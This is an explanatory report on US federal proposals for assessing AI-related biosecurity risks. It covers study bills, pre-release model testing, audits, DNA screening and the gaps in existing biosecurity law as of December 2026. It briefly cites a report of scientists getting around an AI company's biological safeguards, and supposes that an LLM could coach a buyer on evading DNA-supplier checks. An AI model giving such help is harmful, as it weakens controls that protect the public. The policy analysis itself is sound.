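# US federal proposals to assess biosecurity risks from artificial intelligence

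## What Congress is being asked to decide

Since 2023, members of the US Congress have introduced bills to assess whether artificial intelligence could help someone make or release a biological weapon, and in some cases to act on the findings. The proposals range from having the health department study the question and write a report to making companies submit their most capable models for government testing before release. Biosecurity means preventing the deliberate misuse of biological agents, knowledge or materials, as distinct from biosafety, which means preventing accidents. As of early December 2026, Congress hasn't settled the matter, and its current term ends in about a month.

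### Two kinds of AI

In this debate, "AI" refers to two different technologies. A large language model (LLM) is a general AI system that learns mainly from text; ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A biological AI model, often called a biological design tool, learns from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and predicts or designs biological molecules. Steph Guerra, a biologist at the research organisation RAND, explained in its *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that a chatbot produces text, while the biological tools produce genetic sequences.

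The worry about LLMs is that they could give knowledge to someone who wants to cause harm but has little training. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center point to help with searching the literature, reasoning through laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, warns that LLMs could soon drastically lower these informational barriers. Uplift is the usual term for how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. How much uplift today's models give is in dispute.

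The worry about biological AI models is that they might design a molecule or organism that doesn't exist in nature, and that existing defences therefore don't recognise. Scientists have already used AI models to design entirely new viruses, though these infect bacteria, not people. A long string of genetic letters is of little use to a beginner, so the more likely threat is someone with training and a laboratory.

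Guerra's team sorts the dangers into uplift, novelty (weapons unlike anything in nature) and circumvention (helping someone get around the controls on dangerous materials). Uplift comes mostly from LLMs and novelty mostly from biological models, while circumvention could come from either. An LLM might coach a customer on looking legitimate to a DNA supplier, and a biological model might write a harmful sequence that the supplier's screening software fails to flag.

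A testing law would need different tests for chatbots and protein-design models. Hard questions about laboratory technique can help assess what a novice could do with a chatbot, but they don't show whether a protein-design model could produce a more dangerous toxin, which needs its own test. Neither result can be inferred from the other. *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), a Harvard policy paper by Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, makes separate recommendations for general-purpose models, biological data, biological AI tools and DNA synthesis. The boundary between the two technologies is blurring, however, because developers now build AI agents that help to plan and carry out laboratory work.

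Neither kind of model can infect anyone by itself. Someone has to turn the design into physical DNA, by ordering it from a synthesis company or making it on a benchtop machine, then get that DNA working in a living system and test whether it does what the model predicted, which it may well not. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which does nonpartisan research for members of Congress, stresses this in *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). Until someone synthesises and evaluates a design, nobody knows whether it is useful or dangerous in practice.

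A worrying result from a computer-based test is evidence about only one of the steps needed to make a biological weapon. A government can also try to block other steps, most obviously at the point where companies sell the DNA. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", and her team's plan includes disrupting access to materials as well as to information. The physical work is an obstacle, but it can become easier. An LLM can help with a failed experiment as well as with theory, and automated laboratories can already run experiments with little or no human participation. Much of the disagreement over which bill is best is about how far to rely on that obstacle.

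### Three meanings of "risk assessment"

Almost everyone in this debate wants a risk assessment of some sort. They don't all want the same thing.

Some proposals call for a threat assessment, which is a government study of who might cause harm, by what means and how likely it is. It need not involve testing any AI model. The *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023), for example, would have directed the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of the health department that prepares for public health emergencies, to assess the risk that AI could help develop new pathogens or biological weapons. When Senators Ed Markey and Ted Budd introduced the bill, Markey's office (2023) said they wanted the government to understand the danger better.

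Other proposals call for model evaluations, which test what a particular AI model can do or help a user do. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced one such bill, the American AI Security Act, in November 2026. It would have the National Security Agency (NSA) check powerful models before release for abilities that could assist with biological weapons, among other threats, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

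Some proposals call for an audit, in which an outside body checks whether a developer follows its stated safety rules or keeps risk acceptably low. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill of 2026, would have the Commerce Department license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to assess the largest developers.

The three assessments could reach different conclusions about the same LLM. Suppose a new LLM gives excellent laboratory advice. Evaluators would report a dangerous capability. Intelligence analysts might still rate the threat as low if the groups they follow have no laboratory and no interest in getting one. An auditor might find that the developer had followed its own safety policy in every detail, even if the policy was weak. All three assessments would have been done properly, but a member of Congress who had ordered only one would have a misleading picture.

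The burden on companies varies just as much. A government agency does the work of a threat assessment. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, classifies the *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* as applying primarily to government and not to the private sector. Model evaluation requires far more from a developer. Under the Gottheimer bill, the company would have to give the NSA access to the model and details of its training, safety tests and release plans, then wait for the result. An audit examines the company's own conduct. The auditor needs to see internal records and may need to return, since a company that followed its rules during one audit could later abandon them.

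Whether the assessment is compulsory is a separate question. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order rules out reading the framework as a mandatory licence. MeriTalk quotes Gottheimer arguing that the government needs to examine the models before anyone deploys them.

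Proposals for audits are split in the same way. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in September the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures, including internal and external auditors. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would write outside assessment into law.

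### The options as the Congressional Research Service frames them

No statute yet gives a federal agency broad authority over AI, either in general or in the biological sciences. CRS confirmed this in the 16 November 2026 update of its brief, and the reports of 4 December describe new bills and drafts but no new law. CRS asks whether existing policy is good enough, and sets out Congress's options without recommending any. If the policy is good enough, Congress can leave the matter to the executive branch and industry while supervising. Otherwise, it can write existing policy into statute or make new law.

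If Congress does not act, the government would rely on two recent White House policies. The July 2026 policy restricts high-risk life sciences research, and the 5 November policy requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers that check their orders and customers. Both place few duties on AI developers. The July policy generally does not restrict purely computational work unless it involves an entity of concern, such as a country of concern. The November policy's duties fall on DNA suppliers and their customers.

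For the models themselves, the country would depend on the companies' own safety frameworks, such as the one OpenAI published in May 2026, and on the voluntary testing under the June order. The White House can revise a policy in months, which helps when nobody is sure how large the risk is or what the next model will be able to do. But it can also drop a policy just as quickly. The July document, for example, followed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace a policy that the government had issued only in 2024.

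Writing existing policy into statute would make it harder to undo and let Congress extend it. The November policy works through federal funding, so it does not cover buyers who take no federal money. Earlier in 2026, a group of scientists, AI companies and biotechnology firms asked Congress to make DNA order screening mandatory. A law that only required screening would still not cover AI models.

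New law could range from a paragraph ordering a study to a licensing system. The examples in the CRS brief are mild. S. 4363 would have the next national biodefense threat assessment cover the risks of engineering biology, and S. 3952 would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, develop standards and evaluation tools for AI. The bills that drew attention in early December go much further. According to Hashim and colleagues, three of them would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced AI, and would let the government block a dangerous model. The SAFE AI Act would have government staff do the testing, while the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would use independent verification organisations.

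Congress can also choose not to act, which would in effect leave the matter to the executive branch. That is the default if time runs out.

### The calendar

Each Congress lasts two years, and the 119th will end soon, on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't become law by then lapses. A sponsor who still wants it passed has to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where it gets a new number and starts from the beginning. The Markey and Budd bill of 2023 lapsed when the 118th Congress ended.

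The weeks between a November election and 3 January are known as a lame-duck session. Congressional Research Service's *Enactment of Appropriations Measures During Lame Duck Sessions* (2024) explains that the outgoing Congress's members, not the newly elected ones, vote in it. They can still pass bills. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants to use the session to pass his AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security Department order the shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. The AI measures with the most momentum in the year-end defence bill, though, concern chip exports to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push from both parties to attach limits on those exports.

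Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January. Following the 3 November election, they will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Three House races were still open at the end of November (a recount in Minnesota and two runoffs in Louisiana due on 12 December), but none can change who controls the chamber. Reports from 1 and 4 December are consistent with these results.

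Winning both chambers lets Democrats decide which bills come to a vote, but Trump remains president and can veto what they pass. Most Senate bills also need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans, as explained in The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats are about 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate.

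Before the election, Trump promised to "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress. He has since softened a little on healthcare, but AP describes him as hostile to anything that might hinder the AI industry. The Democrats also have no agreed bill to send him. Lawmakers are still divided over what a bill should include and over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

Any AI law that passes the next Congress will therefore probably need support from both parties, and it will most likely start from the bills that are lapsing. Five positions have formed around those bills. Besides those already described, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed mandatory testing in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, and Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar addressed the sale of synthetic DNA in a bill that Fortune (2026) covered. Proposals about biological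 AI models and their training data span all five positions. For example, S. 4069 would have NIST set standards for biological datasets that AI developers use.

| Position | Leading bill or instrument | Who would have to act | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government studies the risk and reports | Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act (S. 2399) | ASPR | Lapsed with the 118th Congress |
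| Developers volunteer their models for federal testing | Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Federal agencies; developers only if they choose | In effect |
| The government tests models before release | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Developers and federal testers | Not enacted; lapses on 3 January |
| Developers assess their models, and licensed private bodies check them | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | The largest developers and their assessors | Under revision; lapses on 3 January |
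| Suppliers screen DNA orders | Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Companies that sell synthetic DNA | Not enacted; lapses on 3 January |

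## What existing biosecurity rules cover, and where AI falls outside them

The bills now before Congress would add to biosecurity rules that deal mostly with pathogens, toxins and the laboratories that hold them. The Congressional Research Service describes the existing rules as a mixture of federal law, federal guidance and self-governance that varies with the experiment and the organism. The main parts are a criminal ban on biological weapons, a registration system for the most dangerous agents, export controls, and conditions on federal research money. None of them requires anyone to test an AI model for biological risk, though some can apply to a person who uses such a model.

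### The ban on biological weapons

Section 175 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon. It applies to everyone, regardless of who funds the work, and covers offences abroad by or against Americans. The maximum sentence is life in prison. The same penalty applies to attempts, conspiracies and knowingly helping a foreign state or an organisation do any of this.

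For a second offence in the same section, prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone planned a weapon. A person can go to prison for up to ten years for knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. The agent need not be on any list, so the offence could cover a previously unknown dangerous organism. But prosecutors would have to overcome any claim that the agent was for genuine research, and Congress wrote into the original act that it did not intend to restrict peaceful science.

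An AI model is not an agent or a toxin, nor a delivery system in any ordinary sense, so training or releasing one isn't in itself an offence under section 175. Someone who gets a chatbot's help while trying to build a weapon is attempting the crime, just as if the help had come from a textbook. But the statute punishes people who act knowingly, and a company that sells access to a general model seldom knows what a particular customer intends. A developer would risk prosecution for building a tool to order for a terrorist group, but probably not for carelessness alone.

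### Listed agents and toxins

The Federal Select Agent Program controls who may hold certain pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* requires the health secretary to set the list by regulation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* currently has 36 entries for the health department alone and eight shared with the Department of Agriculture, which also keeps its own lists.

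Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer a select agent must normally register. This applies to companies and sole proprietors as well as to universities and government laboratories. Under section 175b of the U.S. Code, knowingly possessing a select agent without the required registration carries up to five years in prison. The maximum is ten years for people whom the law bars from having these agents at all, such as fugitives and members of terrorist organisations. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Basis for civil money penalties* adds fines of up to $250,000 per violation for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation.

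The programme covers some synthetic biology, including DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, some genetic material that encodes a listed toxin, and genetically modified versions of listed agents. But the regulation defines synthetic nucleic acids as molecules, so a computer file containing the same sequence isn't a select agent, and neither is an AI model that can generate it.

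The programme's reliance on a list is a more serious limitation if biological AI models improve as some people fear. Officials can add engineered organisms to the list, which already covers laboratory hybrids of two coronaviruses, but only after someone has recognised a danger. An AI model might design something with no close relative on the list, and the laboratory that made it would not have to register it.

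### Exports

Export controls come closer to covering AI because they apply to technical knowledge and software as well as objects. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations control dangerous pathogens and toxins, some laboratory equipment, and technology for producing such items. The State Department separately regulates military goods and know-how. Both sets of rules bind companies and individuals and can apply when someone shares controlled information with a foreign national inside the United States. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation of the Commerce rules can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

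These export controls could apply to a developer's software or related technical data if either falls within a controlled category, but they are a poor substitute for a safety test. A company with only American customers may never need a licence, and the Commerce Department's rules generally exclude software and technology that the developer has already published, which helps anyone releasing an open-weight model. In January 2025 the department issued a control on the trained parameters of the largest closed models, with a threshold based on training compute rather than biological ability. That May, it announced that it would rescind the rule.

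### Conditions on federal research money

The broadest rules on risky experiments are conditions that laboratories accept when they take grant funding. The usual penalty for breaking them is losing that funding.

Some of these conditions concern everyday laboratory safety. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, requires the institutions it supports to follow its guidelines on recombinant and synthetic genetic material. Each must have a biosafety committee and report serious accidents. In August, NIH (2026) proposed a replacement that would also cover naturally occurring human pathogens, toxins and prions. It would still apply only to laboratory research, so it would not cover a team that only trained AI models. Comments closed on 19 October, and NIH has not yet settled the final text.

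Other conditions cover experiments that might produce something more dangerous than what exists in nature. The government's 2024 policy covered dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate work that someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm, and work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. It combined oversight from separate policies of 2012, 2014 and 2017. In January 2025, NIH (2025) told researchers that it intended to apply the policy from 6 May.

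On 5 May, the day before that date, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety and security of biological research. It told officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy. It also targeted "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which broadly means experiments that make a biological agent more harmful. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises federal documents, the order directed agencies to suspend federally funded research of this kind in the United States at least until the new policy was ready. The order also told them to end funding for risky life sciences research in countries of concern and in other foreign countries without adequate oversight.

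NIH carried this out in June with its *Implementation Update* (2025). The notice, which the University of Maine quotes in its guidance to staff, terminated support for dangerous gain-of-function projects by foreign entities in those countries and suspended support for the rest. The suspension was meant to last until the new policy was issued, but that took more than fourteen months.

### The July 2026 policy

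The *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), dated 20 July and released eight days later, replaces the 2024 policy. It relies on a judgement about risk instead of a list of agents. Research counts as dangerous gain of function if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, easier to spread or resistant to treatment. The definition can apply to any biological agent, including a new organism that the Select Agent Program has never listed.

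Federal agencies may not fund research that meets the definition of dangerous gain of function. For research that might meet it, the scientist and a review panel at the institution first weigh the risks and benefits. A single government-wide body then reviews the plan and makes a recommendation, and the funding agency decides. If a funded experiment unexpectedly turns out to be dangerous gain of function, the scientist must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours.

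The policy applies to scientists who receive or apply for federal life sciences funds, institutions that receive them, and the agencies that provide them. A recipient that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and its eligibility for up to five years. Recipients must also confirm that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* points out to institutions that a false assurance could therefore lead to a suit under the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government.

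If a funding proposal includes plans to create a pathogen with a change suggested by an AI model, and doing so would or might meet the definition of dangerous gain of function, the policy applies as it would if a person had suggested the change. If the work stays on the computer, the policy does not prohibit it "unless it involves an entity of concern", even when the researchers are designing novel forms of biological agents.

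Under the policy, "entity of concern" covers research in a country of concern, or research elsewhere abroad by an institution or individual of concern. The exception depends on who does the computing and where, not on what the model can do. A federally funded team in Ohio could train a model that designs pathogens, but it could not use the grant to have even a harmless part of the same work done in a country of concern.

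The policy's definition of serious consequences mentions information hazards, so its drafters evidently knew that knowledge can be dangerous by itself. They still chose not to restrict computational design on that ground. Instead, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments that involve both biology and AI. The policy sets no date for the group to report and gives it no authority over developers. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this limited approach with the administration's warning, in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, that AI could open new routes to making harmful pathogens.

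Scientists disagree about whether the policy will work even for laboratory research. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* promises a single, clear standard in place of several subjective ones. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the vague wording will cause confusion. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), other specialists worry about lost research and argue that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. But in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of risky virology, praises the decision to review borderline cases individually because no list could anticipate everything.

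AI could make those borderline cases harder to judge. Under the policy, research has the potential for a dangerous outcome if people with relevant expertise would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". Experts can usually reason from similar organisms, but they have much less evidence when a design has no close natural relative, and the AI model's prediction may be wrong.

The policy is also not fully in operation. The 120-day deadline for agencies to issue guidance was 17 November. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps previously flagged projects on hold until the agency sets its own requirements. Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes still showed no such requirements on 24 November. Institutions have until mid-January to set up review panels.

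### One project, step by step

A hypothetical project shows how these rules fit together. A company with private investors and no federal money trains a biological AI model. A scientist at a privately funded start-up uses the model to design a genetic sequence, orders the DNA and grows the result. Everyone involved is American and works in the United States.

None of the rules stops the company from training the model or requires a biological safety test when it does. Section 175 and the Select Agent Program don't apply because the company possesses no agent or toxin. The July policy doesn't bind a company outside the federal funding system, and wouldn't prohibit this computational work even if it did. Export controls might apply if the company offered the model abroad or hired a foreign engineer, depending on what the software and its technical data contain.

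The scientist then designs the sequence. It is still only a file, so the Select Agent Program doesn't apply, however alarming the design. Section 175 would apply if the scientist were designing it as part of an attempt to make a weapon, but a prosecutor would need evidence of that purpose. The file alone might not be enough, because a vaccine researcher could have reason to study the same sequence.

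Ordering the DNA is the first step at which a physical object could trigger a rule. If the DNA can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, the supplier must be registered to hold it, and commits a crime by sending it to a buyer that it knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, is unregistered. Neither rule applies if the design matches nothing on the list. Many suppliers check orders voluntarily, but the November policy on DNA screening works through federal funding and doesn't cover this buyer.

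Finally, the scientist grows the organism. If it is a listed agent or a modified version of one, the start-up must be registered, and knowingly keeping it without registration is a crime. A new organism requires no registration. The July policy "strongly" encourages laboratories outside the federal system to adopt equivalent oversight, and failing to do so may count against them if they later seek federal funds. A start-up that never wants a grant can ignore this. It would still break section 175 if it meant to make a weapon, or if it knowingly kept an agent of a kind or in an amount that no peaceful purpose could justify, but a sincere, reckless researcher might do neither.

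The later steps would be quite different with federal money. If the start-up had applied for a life sciences grant to make the organism, the scientist would have had to declare in writing whether the work might be dangerous gain of function. The review body would have examined any plan that might qualify, and the government could not have funded one that did. A university that takes federal life sciences funds but pays for this project with private money must still check the project against the definitions and report it each year if it qualifies, but the funding ban doesn't stop the work. With or without federal money, the company that trained the model has no duty to test it.

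### Bills to put the research rules into law

The July policy acknowledges a gap in its coverage of privately funded research. Its first footnote says that stopping dangerous gain-of-function research by all US entities would require further action by Congress, and assigns an interagency group to explore the options.

Two House bills would give Executive Order 14292 the force of law. Representative Tim Burchett introduced H.R. 3677 in June 2025, and Congress.wiki (2025), a bill-tracking site, describes its main purpose as making the order's protections more durable. Representative Keith Self introduced H.R. 4729 in July, which Congress.wiki describes similarly. Both bills went to the Energy and Commerce and the Science committees, and neither had gone further by early 2026. Either bill would prevent a later president from ending the order's protections just by revoking it. But the order's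 main restrictions concern research funding, so putting them into statute would not by itself forbid dangerous privately funded work or create a test for AI models.

Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act would create an independent Life Sciences Research Security Board within the executive branch, and agencies would need the board's approval before funding high-risk life sciences research. The review body under the July policy only makes recommendations, so a funding agency could overrule it more easily than it could overrule Paul's board. But the board's authority would also be limited to federally funded research, so the hypothetical start-up would not need its approval. All three bills lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes them first.

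### Whether the gaps call for an AI law

Some scientists want AI brought into the existing biosecurity rules. In a *Nature* article featured in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey propose that policies on dual-use research should reflect the risks from AI while recognising the benefits of genetically modifying viruses. Their proposal is narrower than licensing AI developers because it would adjust the rules for scientists who use AI tools.

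The opposing view is that the law already applies where harm becomes possible, when someone turns a design into something physical. Lawyer Ashwin Ram makes a related point in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (2026), calling DNA suppliers the last checkpoint before a dangerous molecule exists. Nextgov reports that the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed this year's open letter asking Congress for mandatory DNA screening.

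A practical reason to prefer rules at the physical stage is that intentions are hard to infer from what someone types. The Congressional Research Service cites a September 2026 report in which Anthropic described people getting around its biological safeguards. The people were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm. Investigators have far more evidence when a laboratory holds an unexplained stock of a dangerous organism.

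But this argument depends on the physical rules applying, and they mostly didn't apply to the hypothetical start-up, because its organism was new and its money was private. Neither gap is specific to AI, since a skilled biologist could have exploited both before protein models existed. Congress could close them without mentioning AI, by regulating dangerous experiments regardless of who funds them and by requiring every DNA supplier to screen orders. People who oppose AI testing because harm happens in the laboratory have good reason to support both changes.

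Those changes could not put any duty on the model's developer. The case for such a duty rests on scale and timing. One model can serve a great many users, and a physical checkpoint has to stop every dangerous one of them. Developers also can't recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so if a weakness in DNA screening is discovered later, it might be too late to address it by restricting the model. The strength of this case depends on whether AI makes the laboratory work easier and whether a test could detect that in advance, neither of which can be settled by pointing to a gap in the law. S. 4363 would also have the next biodefense threat assessment consider how to modernise biosecurity authorities, so the same study could examine both the gaps in laboratory law and the case for new duties on AI developers.

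## Proposals for the government to study the risk and report

The least demanding of the five positions is that the government should find out how large the risk is before it imposes duties on AI developers. A testing law has to define which models it covers, which dangers evaluators look for and what result should delay a release. Congress would have to guess at these if it didn't know who might misuse AI or which steps towards a weapon AI makes easier. Companies can test their own models, but they don't have the government's intelligence on terrorist groups and foreign weapons programmes.

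Studies are also easier to agree on than regulation. They cost developers little or nothing, and several of the bills that would order them have sponsors from both parties. But the bills differ considerably in what they would require the government to find out, and the oldest would require very little.

### The 2023 assessment bill, clause by clause

The Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act (S. 2399) consists of a title and one operative paragraph. The version Markey and Budd introduced would add that paragraph to section 2811 of the Public Health Service Act, which sets out ASPR's duties. The paragraph builds on ASPR's existing duty to keep a current assessment of national security threats that could cause a public health emergency. ASPR could therefore probably do this work already, and the bill would mainly make it look at AI in particular.

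The paragraph requires ASPR to conduct risk assessments and carry out "strategic initiatives or activities". Both must address whether advances in AI "can be used intentionally or unintentionally" to develop novel pathogens, viruses, biological weapons or chemical weapons.

That wording permits a yes-or-no answer. Someone can also use a textbook to develop a weapon, so a careful study would measure uplift as well, but the bill doesn't require it. The paragraph gives open-source models and LLMs as examples but doesn't name biological AI models, though "such as" allows ASPR to include them.

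After that, the bill uses "may" instead of "shall". ASPR's activities "may include" regularly monitoring global catastrophic biological risks and putting a summary of the assessment in the National Health Security Strategy, which the health department sends to Congress every four years. The bill provides no other way for Congress to learn the result, and ASPR could decide not to write the summary.

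The paragraph sets no deadline. The heading in the House version, which AGORA reproduces, refers to a "regular assessment", but the text below it sets no interval. Neither version provides money, so ASPR would have to pay for the work out of its existing budget. Neither gives ASPR the power to obtain a model, test results or internal records from a company. ASPR could fully comply by writing one short assessment and not sharing it outside the department.

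*Budd, Markey Introduce Bipartisan Bills to Prepare for AI Threats*, from the Office of Senator Ted Budd, says that ASPR would conduct comprehensive assessments "and report to Congress", but the bill's text does not require such a report. AGORA's summary makes a similar but smaller mistake, treating the optional summary in the health strategy as compulsory. The confusion may come from a companion bill that the senators introduced at the same time, since FedScoop described the submission to Congress as part of that bill. Changing one "may" to "shall" and adding a date could fix the problem.

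The House version, H.R. 4704, was introduced on 18 July 2023 with three Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. It made no recorded progress before it lapsed.

The companion bill, the Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats Act, would have the health secretary write a strategy for dealing with the misuse of AI, particularly for biological or chemical weapons. MeriTalk's *Senators Want Assessment of AI Created Biosecurity Threats* presented both bills as ways for the government to understand the risk. However, the assessment bill would have ASPR investigate whether the danger exists, while the strategy bill is based on the premise that it does and deals with preparation. Markey and Budd reintroduced the strategy bill on 11 February 2025. The announcement, Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Markey, Budd Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Prepare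 for AI Public Health Threats* (2025), doesn't mention the assessment bill.

### Newer bills with narrower questions

The closest thing to a successor is the U.S. Senate's *Engineering Biology Readiness Act* (2026), S. 4363, which Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, introduced with Budd on 21 April. The text never mentions AI. It concerns engineering biology, the use of engineering methods to reprogram living systems, and defines the risk to include misuse of the field's "methods, tools, or information". A biological AI model easily fits that definition, and a chatbot that gives laboratory advice probably does too. But officials could write the whole analysis and say very little about AI.

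The departments that already share the biodefense threat assessment update it every two years. Under S. 4363, their first findings to Congress after enactment would have to include an analysis of engineering biology, covering the threat, current defensive research, and gaps and overlaps in regulation. They would also have to recommend improvements, with "detailed proposed legislative action" and a cost estimate. This is more useful than the instruction in the 2023 bill because Congress would receive proposed legislation as well as an analysis of the problem. Officials would have to consult life scientists who have had no federal grant or contract for five years, since rules based on federal funding are most likely to miss them.

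The bill would also revive the requirement, which expired in March 2025, to brief Congress annually on the National Biodefense Strategy. The new end date depends on when the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027 is enacted, which suggests that the sponsors hoped to attach their bill to that act.

The study bill that has progressed furthest is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2025), H.R. 1736. It would require the Department of Homeland Security to send Congress an assessment within a year of enactment and annually for five years after that. Each assessment would have to analyse the previous calendar year's incidents in which a foreign terrorist organisation or individual used or tried to use generative AI to spread extremist messages and recruit, or to improve their ability to develop or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear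 (CBRN) weapons. The department would publish the unclassified part and brief the relevant committees within 30 days, and the FBI and the intelligence agencies would have to share what they knew.

Fixed dates and publication correct the most obvious faults of the 2023 bill, but the required analysis covers only past incidents. If no terrorist tried to make a biological weapon with a chatbot last year, the department could truthfully report no such incidents, even if the models had become much more capable. The analysis would also include only attempts that someone noticed, and a competent group would try hard to hide its work. The department would be free to go beyond this minimum, and a good assessment would do so.

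Congress Docket's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* reports that a committee approved the bill 21–0 in September 2025 and that the House passed it by voice vote on 19 November. The bill went to the Senate's homeland security committee the next day, and LegiScan's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* showed no further action as of early September 2026. In June 2026, Senators Rick Scott and Cynthia Lummis introduced a counterpart, the U.S. Senate's *Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act* (2026), S. 4762. It was also still in committee in September.

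Representative Sheri Biggs, a South Carolina Republican, drafted an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would have the Director of National Intelligence assess China's military use of biotechnology within 180 days, including its potential to develop biological weapons. The Defense Department would write a strategy for including foreign biotechnology threats in its planning, and a new contact group would monitor Chinese investment in American biotechnology. The amendment doesn't mention AI either. The closest it comes is bioinformatics, the computer analysis of biological data. It would require a full threat assessment, but only of China, while most of the worry about LLMs concerns amateurs rather than governments.

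| Proposal | Who does the work | What they have to find out or plan | What Congress would receive | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act (S. 2399, H.R. 4704) | ASPR | Whether AI can be used to develop pathogens or biological or chemical weapons | Nothing compulsory; no deadline | Lapsed with the 118th Congress |
| Health department strategy bill | Health secretary | How to prepare for the misuse of AI | The strategy | Reintroduced February 2025; not enacted |
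| Engineering Biology Readiness Act (S. 4363) | Departments that share the biodefense threat assessment | How ready the country is for engineering biology risks | Analysis and draft legislation with the next two-yearly findings | Not enacted |
| Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act (H.R. 1736, S. 4762) | Homeland Security | How terrorists used or tried to use generative AI | First report within a year, then annually for five years | Passed the House; not enacted |
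| Biggs amendment on biotechnology threats | Defense Department; Director of National Intelligence | How China uses biotechnology for military purposes | Intelligence assessment within 180 days | Apparently dropped |

### The defence bill as a vehicle

Congress passes a defence authorisation act nearly every year, so sponsors of small measures often try to attach them to it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the House passed its version of this year's bill, H.R. 8800, by only 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. A week earlier, the Senate had failed to open debate on its own version, with 50 of the 60 votes it needed. As late as mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House text with the Senate armed services committee's version.

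The Biggs amendment seems to have been dropped before the House vote. The House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* page marks an early version as withdrawn. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* list of floor amendments lists three amendments under her name, on critical minerals, fighter aircraft and faith-based digital platforms. She had offered an amendment with the same title to the previous year's defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*. That one presumably didn't become law either, since she tried again.

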